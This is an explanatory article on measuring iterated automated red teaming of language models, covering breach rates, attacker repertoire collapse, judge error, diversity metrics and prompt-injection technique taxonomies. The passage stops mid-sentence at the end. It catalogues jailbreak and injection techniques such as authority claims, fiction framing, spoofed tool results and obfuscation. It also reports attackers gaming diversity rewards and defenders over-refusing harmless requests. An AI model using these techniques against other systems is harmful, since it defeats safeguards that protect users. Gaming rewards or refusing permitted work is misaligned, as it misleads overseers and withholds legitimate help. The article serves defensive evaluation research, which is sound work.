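# Telling real defense gains from attacker repertoire exhaustion in iterated red teaming

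## What a falling breach rate can mean

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now automate much of it. One model, the attacker, writes attacks on another, the defender. A judge, which may be a third model, a trained classifier or a script that inspects a log, decides which attacks worked. The developer retrains the defender on the successful attacks and repeats the process.

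Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for writing malware. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and intended to make the system act against its user or developer.

Developers track iterated red teaming mainly by the breach rate, which is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. (Papers call it the attack success rate, or ASR.) The breach rate usually falls over the rounds. It can fall because the defender has become harder to break, but it can fall just as far because the attacker, which also changes over the rounds, no longer produces the attacks that would still work.

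### One round of the loop

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the loop that OpenAI uses against prompt injection. Slightly simplified, one pass goes like this:

1. The loop draws a scenario: a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker (posting a secret key to an outside address, say) and a place where the attack may go, such as the text of one tool response.
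2. The attacker writes an attack. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules of the scenario. The defender meets the rest.
4. The judge scores the outcome.
5. Training pushes the attacker toward whatever succeeded, and pushes the defender toward resisting it while still finishing the original task.

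*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a much smaller loop. The attacker, an open 14-billion-parameter model, wrote 1,536 jailbreak attempts, 16 for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged the defender's answers, and a reinforcement learning step made the attacker more likely to produce the kinds of attack that had succeeded. The attacker then wrote a new batch and trained again. After that, the defender trained on up to 64 examples that ranked a short refusal above the harmful answer it had given, and up to 32 that ranked answering a harmless request above refusing it. Each run consisted of twelve such rounds.

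The breach rate may not fall smoothly. In OpenAI's controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip each time the defender patched a strategy, then recover once the attacker switched to another. A developer who stopped at the bottom of a dip would have seen a reassuringly low breach rate even though the defender was about to fail.

### Two factors in one number

A technique is a way of constructing an attack, such as role play or a false claim of authority, as distinct from the attack's wording and its goal. The techniques an attacker produces with non-negligible probability make up its repertoire. Write *s* for the share of attacks that use a given technique and *f* for the defender's failure rate on that technique. The breach rate is then

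breach rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Training the defender lowers the *f* terms. Training the attacker moves the *s* terms. Either can bring the total down.

In this example, an attacker with three techniques has a breach rate of 52% in round 1. The table shows two possible later histories, a steady loop in which the attacker's mix of techniques stays the same and a narrowed loop in which the attacker has come to rely on technique A.

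| Technique | Round 1: share | Round 1: failure rate | Steady loop: share | Steady loop: failure rate | Narrowed loop: share | Narrowed loop: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 50% | 9% | 90% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 9% | 5% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 5% | 50% |
| **Breach rate** | | **52%** | | **9%** | | **9%** |

Both loops have a 9% breach rate. In the steady loop, the defender has improved against every attack. In the narrowed loop, it has learned to stop only A, and the attacker rarely tries B or C. Against the round 1 mix, the narrowed loop's defender fails 24.5% of the time (2.5 points from A, 12 from B, 10 from C). So 27.5 points of that loop's 43-point fall came from better defense and 15.5 from the changed mix.

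That split depends on which change is calculated first. If the mix changes first, while the failure rates stay at their round 1 values, the breach rate rises to 58.5% because A was the defender's weakest point. Fixing A then accounts for a fall of 49.5 points, and the change of mix accounts for a rise of 6.5 points. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Holding the round 1 shares fixed shows how the new defender would do against the old attacks, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

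Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a breach rate estimates a quantity defined only for a stated distribution of attacks and a stated criterion of success. Two rates based on different distributions may not be comparable, however many attacks went into each. Anyone who splits a fall in the breach rate into changes in defense and changes in the mix of attacks therefore has to say which attack shares were held fixed.

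The reweighting also needs data on attacks that a narrowed attacker rarely tries. If B makes up 5% of 1,000 attacks, the failure rate on B rests on 50 attempts, with a standard error of about 7 points. Replaying stored round 1 attacks would add data, but the defender may have trained on those texts, so new attacks built with the old techniques are a better test.

Suppose there is also a technique D that the attacker uses in neither round. Its share is zero, so its term in the sum is zero however often the defender would fail on D. Reweighting can't recover the failure rate on D, because there are no attempts to reweight. If the defender would fail on D 80% of the time and an outside attacker used D for a quarter of their attacks, even the steady loop's defender, which fails on 9% of other attacks, would fail about 27% of the time overall.

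*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap when it ran four automated red-teaming tools on the same 46 scenarios in ten agent applications. The best single tools each broke 15 scenarios, while the four together broke 18. A developer who used only one of the best tools would have recorded three breakable scenarios as safe. The gap may be partly due to luck, since some of those scenarios broke in only one run, but it is still the reason for testing with attackers kept out of the red-teaming loop.

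### Exhaustion, collapse and stalled learning

Three different things can be wrong with an attacker whose success rate has dropped.

*Repertoire exhaustion* occurs when the defender resists everything the attacker produces, but attacks outside the attacker's repertoire would still work. It depends on both the attacker and the defender, and it can happen whether the attacker's repertoire is broad or narrow. *Mode collapse* is a change in the attacker, whose repertoire shrinks during training, usually to a few techniques that succeeded early. *Stalled learning* is a failure of the training process, in which updates no longer improve the attacker.

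In Tava's runs, the attacker narrowed while it was learning fast, so collapse is not the same as stalled learning, though the two are easy to confuse. By round 12, the spread among attacks on the same request had shrunk to between 61 and 63% of the untrained attacker's. Over the same period, first-try success against a frozen copy of the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58 and 85%. According to automated labels, framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% at the end. The breach rate against the defender in training also rose. Collapse does not by itself lower the breach rate, but it means the rate will fall sharply once the defender learns to resist the few techniques that remain.

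Stalled learning shows up differently, in the share of goals on which some attacks succeed and others fail. The reinforcement learning method in these loops scores each attack against the other attacks on the same goal, so if all of them fail or all succeed, the attacker learns nothing from that goal. In Tava's runs, the share of goals with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%, and a rule that would have ended a run after six consecutive attempts without enough signal never triggered.

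*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that when the attacker and defender both started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. This imbalance created the conditions for a stall. Training the attacker for a while first produced a safer defender.

An attacker that has exhausted its repertoire can stop learning, because when every attempt fails, comparing them gives no training signal, and the repertoire doesn't grow. The defender can be getting stronger at the same time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of framings (why training causes this is covered in a later section). Yet the breach rate of the defender trained against their stronger attacker fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It fell proportionally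 less, from 39.3% to 24.0%, on a collection of publicly circulated role-play jailbreaks. Exhaustion and a better defender can both lower the breach rate, so a developer needs to work out how much of the fall each accounts for.

### Attacks that never reach the defender

The breach rate can also fall because the attacker model refuses to attack. Most language models have safety training, so a model asked to write a jailbreak may decline. Counting that refusal as an attempt without a breach makes the defense look stronger than it is.

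If the attacker refuses a fraction *r* of the time, the recorded breach rate is the true rate multiplied by (1 − *r*). A defender that fails on 20% of the attacks it meets will have a recorded breach rate of 18% if the attacker refuses 10% of the time, and 8% if it refuses 60% of the time.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker and ran it against three commercial models in 15 conversations of up to ten turns. The attacker still refused three times, each time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It breached Gemini in one conversation in five and Claude Opus 4.6 in two in five, but Gemini faced fewer real attacks, so the two rates are not comparable. Even without the refusals, one conversation per pairing would have been too few to show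 much.

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's refusals in the conversation history may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training, though three events are too few to establish this. If it is right, a defender that learns to refuse more firmly would also make its attacker refuse more often. The breach rate would then fall both because the defender resists more attacks and because the attacker attempts fewer.

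Other groups met the same obstacle while building training loops. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found that an off-the-shelf Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they trained it on worked examples before starting the loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw reasoning models recognize the task as adversarial and censor their own output. They also found that attackers sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, a failure that was common in long conversations.

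Removing an attacker model's refusals does not make it good at attacking, so a refusal count of zero is not evidence that the attacks were good. In one set of tests, a Llama model with its refusal behavior stripped out broke GPT-4.1 on 14% of requests in a single turn, while a slightly smaller model trained to attack succeeded on 72.5%.

To check for this, evaluators can log undelivered attacks separately, compute the breach rate over delivered attacks only, and report the undelivered share for every round. Zhou and colleagues similarly separate execution failures from completed attacks and count only completed runs. Someone also has to read the log, because events can be mislabeled. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated penetration tests, all 91 events that the software had recorded as refusals by Claude were error messages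 from an overloaded server. Leaving out undelivered attacks can also skew the comparison between rounds if the attacker refuses mostly on certain goals. Comparing rounds only on the goals that got a delivered attack in both avoids this problem.

Drift is harder to spot because a drifting attacker keeps producing messages. In early 30-turn runs, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to lose its objective after about 15 turns and to copy the defender's polite tone. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the defender for its insights. He attributes this to training on single-turn examples, which led the attacker to match the courteous, helpful text that filled more of its context as the conversation grew. Shortening the conversations to ten turns and adding an instruction to stay on target reduced the attacker's failures.

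Detecting drift requires scoring each attack turn on whether it still pursues the goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues make such a score part of the attacker's reward. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser version, which rewards the attacker when its rewritten prompt matches the original in being harmful or harmless. Simple filters can miss drift. Tava's filter rejects messages that are very short, are very long or open with a stock refusal, so it would pass a polite thank-you note that no longer pursues the goal.

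### Judge error

The judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses real breaches, and it flags harmless answers. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reading as

recorded rate = (detection rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, and both systems truly fail half the time. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. The same error can distort a comparison of one defender before and after retraining. Suppose the defender truly fails 20% of the time in both rounds, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless answers each time. If retraining changes the style of the harmful answers so that the judge catches 50% of them instead of 90%, the recorded breach rate drops from 22% to 14% even though the defender fails just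 as often.

False alarms also set a minimum for the measured breach rate. At a 5% false alarm rate, even a perfect defender has a measured breach rate of 5%. If the measurement also catches 90% of real breaches, a measured rate of 9% corresponds to a true rate of just under 5%. This matters most in late rounds, when real breaches are rare.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight common judges at about that level. Each judge scored the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had marked 48 as successful attacks. The annotator's rates for the two models under attack were 4.2% and 5.0%. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier, a common choice and the kind of judge in Tava's loop, missed 21 of the 48. On one judge that scored from 1 to 5, raising the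 cutoff for success from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The labels come from a single annotator, so they are more a reference point than the truth, but the spread among the judges does not depend on them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge accuracy dropped to near chance when the attack, the defender or the topic shifted. The study tested four judges on a set of answers, half of which human labelers had called harmful and half harmless, so the errors include missed breaches as well as false alarms. But the labelers saw only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged, so the data exclude any breach that judge missed. Using several judges helps, but less than one would hope. In a shorter account of the ADVERSA pilot, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues report that pairs of leading models gave the same score on a five-point scale only 41 to 60% of the time. They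 disagreed mostly over how firm a refusal was, and all the judges agreed on the four breaches.

To check whether grading explains a falling breach rate, evaluators can keep the judge, its prompt and its cutoff the same throughout, and have people label a sample of both passed and flagged answers from every round. When successful attacks are very rare, someone can read them all. Wallace and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 on a set of human-written injections and found that the only recorded success was a grading mistake.

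### Attempt budgets and blanket refusal

Many breach rates count a scenario as broken if any of several tries works. ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken within *k* tries, depends heavily on *k*. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 5%, twenty tries break 64% of scenarios and five tries break 23%. A team that makes fewer tries per scenario in a later round can therefore see a large fall in the breach rate even if the defender hasn't changed.

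Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons with this flaw, including one that set the best of 392 tries for one method against a single try for another. In their own test on a Llama 2 model, they repeated each unmodified request 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one judged success. Budgets can also shrink unintentionally, for example when an attacker's refusals use up turns. Evaluators can avoid these problems by logging every try and reporting results at the same *k*, counted in delivered attacks, for every round. They should also report the single-try rate. At the end of Tava's three runs, ASR@8 was 100% in all of them, while ASR@1 ranged from 58% to 81%.

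Finally, a defender can bring its breach rate to zero by refusing everything. Most loops guard against this by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training. Wen and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and penalize refusals of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues have the attacker make harmless requests look suspicious, so that the defender cannot treat every request as an attack. *CHASE* (2026) instead describes a loop that leaves harmless prompts out of training and relies on the frozen part of the model to keep it helpful.

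However the defender is trained, the check for over-refusal is to report its refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests, some of which resemble attacks, next to the breach rate each round. For agents, the equivalent measure is how often they complete the original task. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, the defender trained against their stronger attacker cut its breach rate on the adversarial prompts of the WildJailbreak benchmark from 85.9 to 21.2%, but the share of the benchmark's harmless lookalikes it answered also fell, from 99.2 to 88.8%.

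## Measuring how different attacks are

An attacker can lose most of its repertoire and still write thousands of attacks that look different. Suppose it writes two emails for an AI assistant to read, posing as the user's manager in both. It requests a password file in one and a bank transfer in the other. The emails share few words and cover different topics, but both rely on a false claim of authority, so a defender that has learned to distrust such claims will resist both.

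Researchers measure how attacks differ in wording, meaning and technique. To find out whether an attacker's repertoire has narrowed, a developer mostly needs to compare techniques, which are also the hardest of the three to measure.

### Wording

The usual measure of wording is self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with one or more reference texts. Its standard form is

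BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in the references, and b lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the references. Self-BLEU takes each attack in a batch, uses the other attacks as its references, and averages the scores. One minus that average is a diversity score. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) uses it for the text half of attacks on models that read both images and text.

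A simpler, complementary measure is the near-duplicate share, the percentage of attacks whose similarity to at least one other attack exceeds a stated cutoff. It reveals copying that an average over pairs can hide. If a batch of 100 consists of 50 unrelated attacks and one copy of each, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs match, but the near-duplicate share is 100%.

An attacker can score well on measures like these without learning anything new. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found this with RL-Hammer, the attacker in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write prompt injections. When rewarded only for success, it tended to reuse one pattern for every goal. They then added a reward for diversity and tried several measures of it in separate runs. The table shows the original attacker and two trained with a diversity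 reward. Lower similarity means more measured diversity.

| Reward | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a model judge | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Success and low BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Success and low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each attacker lowered the similarity measure it was rewarded for lowering. The researchers read the attacks and found that the BLEU-trained attacker had changed capitalization and swapped words, while the embedding-trained attacker had put an irrelevant question in front of the same core injection.

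A second measure can expose this kind of gaming, but not reliably, so someone still has to read a sample of the attacks. The BLEU-trained attacker's embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, which should have raised suspicion. But the model judge rated the embedding-trained attacks as almost entirely different, even though that run had no reward for fooling the judge.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also found that different random seeds led to different patterns, so attacks pooled from several training runs may be more varied than those from any single run.

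### Meaning

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. For *k* attacks with embeddings x₁ to xₖ, all scaled to length 1, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

d = average of (1 − xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs

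The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. It arranges them in a *k*-by-*k* matrix, divides the matrix by *k*, and computes

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the result. The score is the effective number of distinct attacks. It equals 1 if all the attacks are identical and *k* if they are all unrelated, so it is only comparable between batches of the same size.

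The mean distance and the Vendi score can lead to very different conclusions about diversity. If 100 attacks consist of 50 copies each of two unrelated templates, the mean distance is about 0.5, because about half of all pairs contain one attack from each template, and the Vendi score is 2. If each of the 100 attacks is instead at a distance of 0.5 from every other, the mean distance is still 0.5, but the Vendi score is about 19. A developer who tracked only the mean distance could therefore miss that the attacks had narrowed to two templates.

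A more basic problem with both measures is that embeddings mostly reflect what an attack asks for. To measure how much, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, had a model combine 50 harmful requests with five techniques from one published list and nine from another. They compared the resulting prompts using two encoders.

| Technique list | Encoder | Same goal, same technique | Same goal, different technique | Different goal, same technique |
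|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the technique lowers the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal lowers it by 0.28 to 0.37. So an attacker that uses one trick on 50 goals will look more varied than one that uses many tricks on one goal. A developer could also raise the measured diversity between rounds just by adding new goals. The true effect of technique may be somewhat larger than the table shows, since a model does not always use the technique it is told to use.

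### Taking the goal out

The simplest remedy is to compare only attacks on the same goal, as Tava's measure of spread does. This shows whether the attacker varies its attempts at one goal, but not whether it uses the same few scripts for every goal.

Comparing attacks across goals requires removing the goal first. One way is to replace the words that state it, along with any names, addresses and account numbers, with placeholders before computing the embedding. Song and colleagues instead remove the goal from the embedding itself, using a method called LEACE. It works roughly like this:

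1. Label each attack's embedding with the goal the attack pursued.
2. Average the embeddings for each goal. The differences between these averages show how the embedding changes with the goal.
3. Adjust the embeddings, changing them as little as possible, so that all the averages coincide. No linear classifier can then recover the goal.
4. Measure distances between the adjusted embeddings.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier removed the goal in a similar way, and it reports "attack diversity" and "attack style diversity" separately.

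Removing the goal can greatly change attackers' diversity scores and their ranking. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, a jailbreak generator called ADV-LLM scored 0.305 for diversity across goals before the adjustment and 0.004 after it, so nearly all of its apparent variety came from the list of requests. Crescendo, which escalates its requests over several turns, fell from first to third, and CoFiBreak rose from a tie for fifth to first. CoFiBreak's rise is weaker evidence than ADV-LLM's fall, because Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak with a reward that uses the same adjustment.

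The method removes only linear information about the labeled goals, so nonlinear traces and distinctions finer than the labels can remain. It can also remove real differences in technique. If an attacker uses role play for every phishing goal and false authority for every malware goal, the averages for the two kinds of goal differ partly because of technique, and the method removes that difference too.

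Another approach is to use an encoder that is less sensitive to topic. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, instructed an encoder to represent how a prompt is built rather than what it asks for, then grouped attacks by their embeddings. Agreement between these groups and human-designed technique classes was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly better than without the instruction. Embeddings are therefore a useful cross-check, but they are far from a direct measure of technique.

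### Technique

Measuring technique directly requires a taxonomy (a list of defined techniques) and someone or something to label each attack. The survey by Damianakis and Psounis introduces PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. It sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of the attack's goal or the channel that delivers it. Each of its six classes corresponds to a part of the injection that an attacker can change while asking for the same thing.

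| Class | What the attacker changes | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Override, added step in a task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Fabricated dialogue, counterfeit tool result |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Encoding, switching languages |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Authority claim, urgency |
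| Scenario framing | The situation | Persona, fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forced format, ban on refusing |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Most attacks have several labels. In a collection of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, the median template combined three techniques from two classes.

Given such labels, *coverage* is the fraction of techniques in the taxonomy with at least one successful attack. It says nothing about balance, because a technique counts once whether it accounts for one success or a thousand. Two other measures fill that gap. If *p* is the share of attacks that use a given technique, and the taxonomy has *K* techniques,

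normalized entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

Normalized entropy runs from 0, when the attacker uses one technique, to 1, when it uses all of them equally. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two attacks drawn at random use different techniques. Entropy responds more to rare techniques, and Gini-Simpson to dominant ones. In the previous section's example, the attacker's shares went from 50, 30 and 20% to 90, 5 and 5%. Coverage would be 3 out of 3 both times, provided each technique worked at least once, while normalized entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.36 and Gini-Simpson from 0.62 to 0.19.

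*K* should be the number of techniques in the taxonomy. If *K* is instead the number of techniques the attacker used, an attacker that splits its attempts evenly between two techniques gets a perfect score.

These formulas assume one technique per attack. For attacks that combine several, the Jaccard distance compares whole sets of labels:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (techniques in both attacks) / (techniques in either attack)

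If one attack combines an authority claim with urgency and another combines an authority claim with a persona, they share one of the three techniques they use between them, so their distance is 0.67. The average distance over all pairs of attacks shows whether an attacker keeps using the same combination.

### More breaches, fewer vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows how far coverage and the breach rate can diverge. ASPIRE is a red-teaming system for AI agents with two parts that propose tests. Explore looks for new kinds of weakness, and Exploit repairs near misses and extends attacks that already worked. The researchers count each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and injection location as a unique vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeded.

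| Search | Breach rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who chose by breach rate would have picked the exploit-only search over the explore-only search and found less than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities. If the two searches ran about the same number of tests, this would have happened even though the exploit-only search had more successful attacks.

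The count depends on the unit, though: one method that works in ten places counts as ten vulnerabilities, so 81 against 24 is not a ratio of techniques. Diversity in one dimension also doesn't guarantee diversity in another. With a smaller model as the attacker, ASPIRE's entropy over injection methods barely changed (0.77, against 0.78 for the larger model), but its entropy over consequences dropped from 0.90 to 0.59.

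Breach rate and coverage can also rank defenses differently. In ASPIRE's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, the PI-Guard filter lowered the breach rate by 10.4 points and the MELON defense by 1.4. But MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities (18.8%, versus 12.5% for PI-Guard), as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AUTOPI*. None of the three defenses tested reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

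### Comparing at equal numbers of successes

Raw coverage is misleading in iterated red teaming because it tends to grow with the number of successes, which usually become rarer in later rounds. Suppose an attacker succeeds ten times in round 2, seven times with technique A and once each with B, C and D. In round 8 it succeeds four times, twice with A and once each with B and C. Coverage has dropped from four techniques to three, which looks like a narrower repertoire but may only reflect the smaller number of successes.

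Rarefaction, a method from ecology, corrects for this. It asks how many techniques one would expect to see in a random sample of *n* successes:

expected techniques = Σ [1 − C(N − Nₜ, n) / C(N, n)]

Here N is the total number of successes, Nₜ is the number that use technique *t*, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Any four successes from round 2 must include A, because only three don't use it. Each of B, C and D appears in a sample of four with probability 1 − 126/210, or 0.4. The expected number of techniques is therefore 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, compared with 3 for round 8. By this measure the later successes are more varied, although four successes are too few to prove it.

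Song and colleagues used rarefaction and a list of 397 strategy labels to compare CoFiBreak with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA against three leading models.

### AutoPI

AutoPI is an attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built to cover as many techniques as possible. For each scenario it can use up to 529 attempts:

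1. It tries a fixed injection that ships with the benchmark, called the seed.
2. It asks a model to write one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the 131 in PIAtlas plus one added entry).
3. It rewrites each failed injection up to three times within the same sub-technique, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong.

It stops at the first success. A second version skips the sweep and makes up to 601 attempts using the seed and rewrites of it.

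Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three recent attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the defender. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies collected beforehand against the same defender. Climbing the Hill is a model trained with reinforcement learning against increasingly robust defenders. AutoDojo uses a language model to optimize injections in a loop.

To measure coverage, they labeled the first successful attack on each broken scenario, whichever attacker wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each text three times, in separate calls, without being given the attacker, the scenario or the intended technique. It had to quote the words that supported each label, and a label counted if at least two of the three calls assigned it. One researcher ruled on disputed labels in a sample of 64 texts. Measured against those rulings, a single call had an F1 score of 0.89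 at the technique level. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1.

Labeling the finished text was necessary because only 78% of the successful attacks in AutoPI's sweep showed the technique the model was told to use.

| Attacker | Breach rate at equal computing cost | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques per 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
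| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 |
| AutoPI, seed rewrites only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | – |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| AutoDojo | – | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 |

(AutoDojo has no overall breach rate because it skips the hardest of the four task suites. The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which the three rival attackers had more than their equal-cost budget.)

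Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but more than 99% of its successes included an authority claim, and 95% argued that the defender had an obligation. A defender trained on those successes would see few attacks without these two features. The two versions of AutoPI show the same tradeoff between success rate and variety within one system. With 529 attempts each, the seed-rewriting version broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the sweep broke 42.9% using 31.

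When each attacker has 98 successes, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. On a second benchmark, with 41 scenarios, the sweep trails PIMiner. At eight successes per attacker, PIMiner's showed 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill's 13.5 and the sweep's 8.8. This reversal comes largely from sample size. If the AgentDojo results are cut to eight successes, PIMiner leads there too, by 14.3 to 10.1, and the sweep overtakes it only from about 60 successes on. PIMiner uses about five techniques in each attack, so its first few successes show many techniques and later ones repeat them. Because rarefaction curves can cross, it is better to report the whole curve than one point on it.

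The comparison is also circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis also compared embeddings with the goal masked, which requires no taxonomy. Across all broken scenarios, PIMiner matched the sweep on Vendi score with one encoder and led on both measures with another. On the scenarios that the seed did not break, the sweep led with both encoders. So the sweep's variety is not just an artifact of the labels, though its advantage over PIMiner looks smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

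The sweep also missed three techniques that worked for the other attackers: fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal. AutoPI stops at the first success and tries most obfuscation late, so some of its gaps may reflect the order of the sweep.

### Attack length

Length affects all these measures. The median successful attack from AutoPI's sweep had 31 words, against 70 for AutoDojo, 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill. A longer attack has room for more techniques, which raises coverage when there are few successes and can make the attacker look more varied. But longer lists of labels also overlap more, which tends to lower the Jaccard distance and make the attacker look less varied.

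The number of techniques per attack probably has a modest effect on the Jaccard distance. If attacks drew their techniques at random from a list of 34, the average distance would be 0.96 between two attacks with two techniques each and 0.90 between two attacks with six each. The gaps in the AutoPI comparison are much larger than this difference of 0.06. Real attackers don't draw at random, so this is only a rough guide.

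Embeddings have a related problem. The goal probably influences an attack's embedding more when the attack is short, because the goal may take up half of a 31-word injection but only a small part of a 219-word one.

Training can also change the length of attacks. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that without a reward for following a set format, RL-Hammer's attacks became very long and repetitive. A developer comparing rounds should report each round's median attack length and average number of labels per attack, and check whether the result holds among attacks of similar length.

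### Where technique lists fall short

A taxonomy contains only techniques that somebody has described. Damianakis and Psounis checked PIAtlas against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that none needed a seventh class. That is good evidence that the classes cover what people have written down, but it can't rule out techniques that no one has noticed. Under the PIAtlas rules, an injection that fits nothing else gets the label for a plain instruction. If an attacker invents a new technique, the labels may therefore file it under the most basic one, and coverage won't change. A developer can look for this by reading successful attacks with only the plain label, especially against a defender that normally resists plain instructions. (Statistical estimates of unseen techniques are the subject of the next section.)

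A coverage figure that counts single techniques also leaves out combinations. AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples, and a defender might resist every technique alone but still fail against two together.

Errors by the labeling model can also inflate coverage. A technique counts as covered after one success, so a single false label can fill a gap, and the risk grows with the number of successes. Suppose the labeler wrongly assigns a certain technique to one attack in 200. The chance of at least one false credit is 22% with 50 successes and 92% with 500. Requiring several labelers to agree helps if their errors are independent. Requiring two or more successes per technique also helps.

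Missing labels can also skew a comparison. In the AutoPI study, the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labeling calls. This removed 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke on AgentDojo from the coverage count, along with 5% of those that Climbing the Hill broke and almost none of those that AutoPI broke. If the filter blocked particular techniques, the coverage figures for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill are too low. Within a red-teaming loop, a developer who switches to a new labeling model should relabel the old rounds with it.

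Coverage figures from different papers are rarely comparable because their taxonomies differ so much. Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak with seven strategies and evaluated it with 397. ASPIRE counts where an injection is placed, which PIAtlas deliberately ignores. Within PIAtlas, coverage also depends on the level of detail. On AgentDojo, AutoPI's sweep, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill all cover 100% of the classes, but they cover 91, 65 and 62% of the techniques and 59, 36 and 29% of the sub-techniques, respectively.

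### Novelty against past attacks

The measures so far describe the variety of one batch. Novelty is the distance between an attack and the attacks that came before it. Song and colleagues compute it with nearest neighbors:

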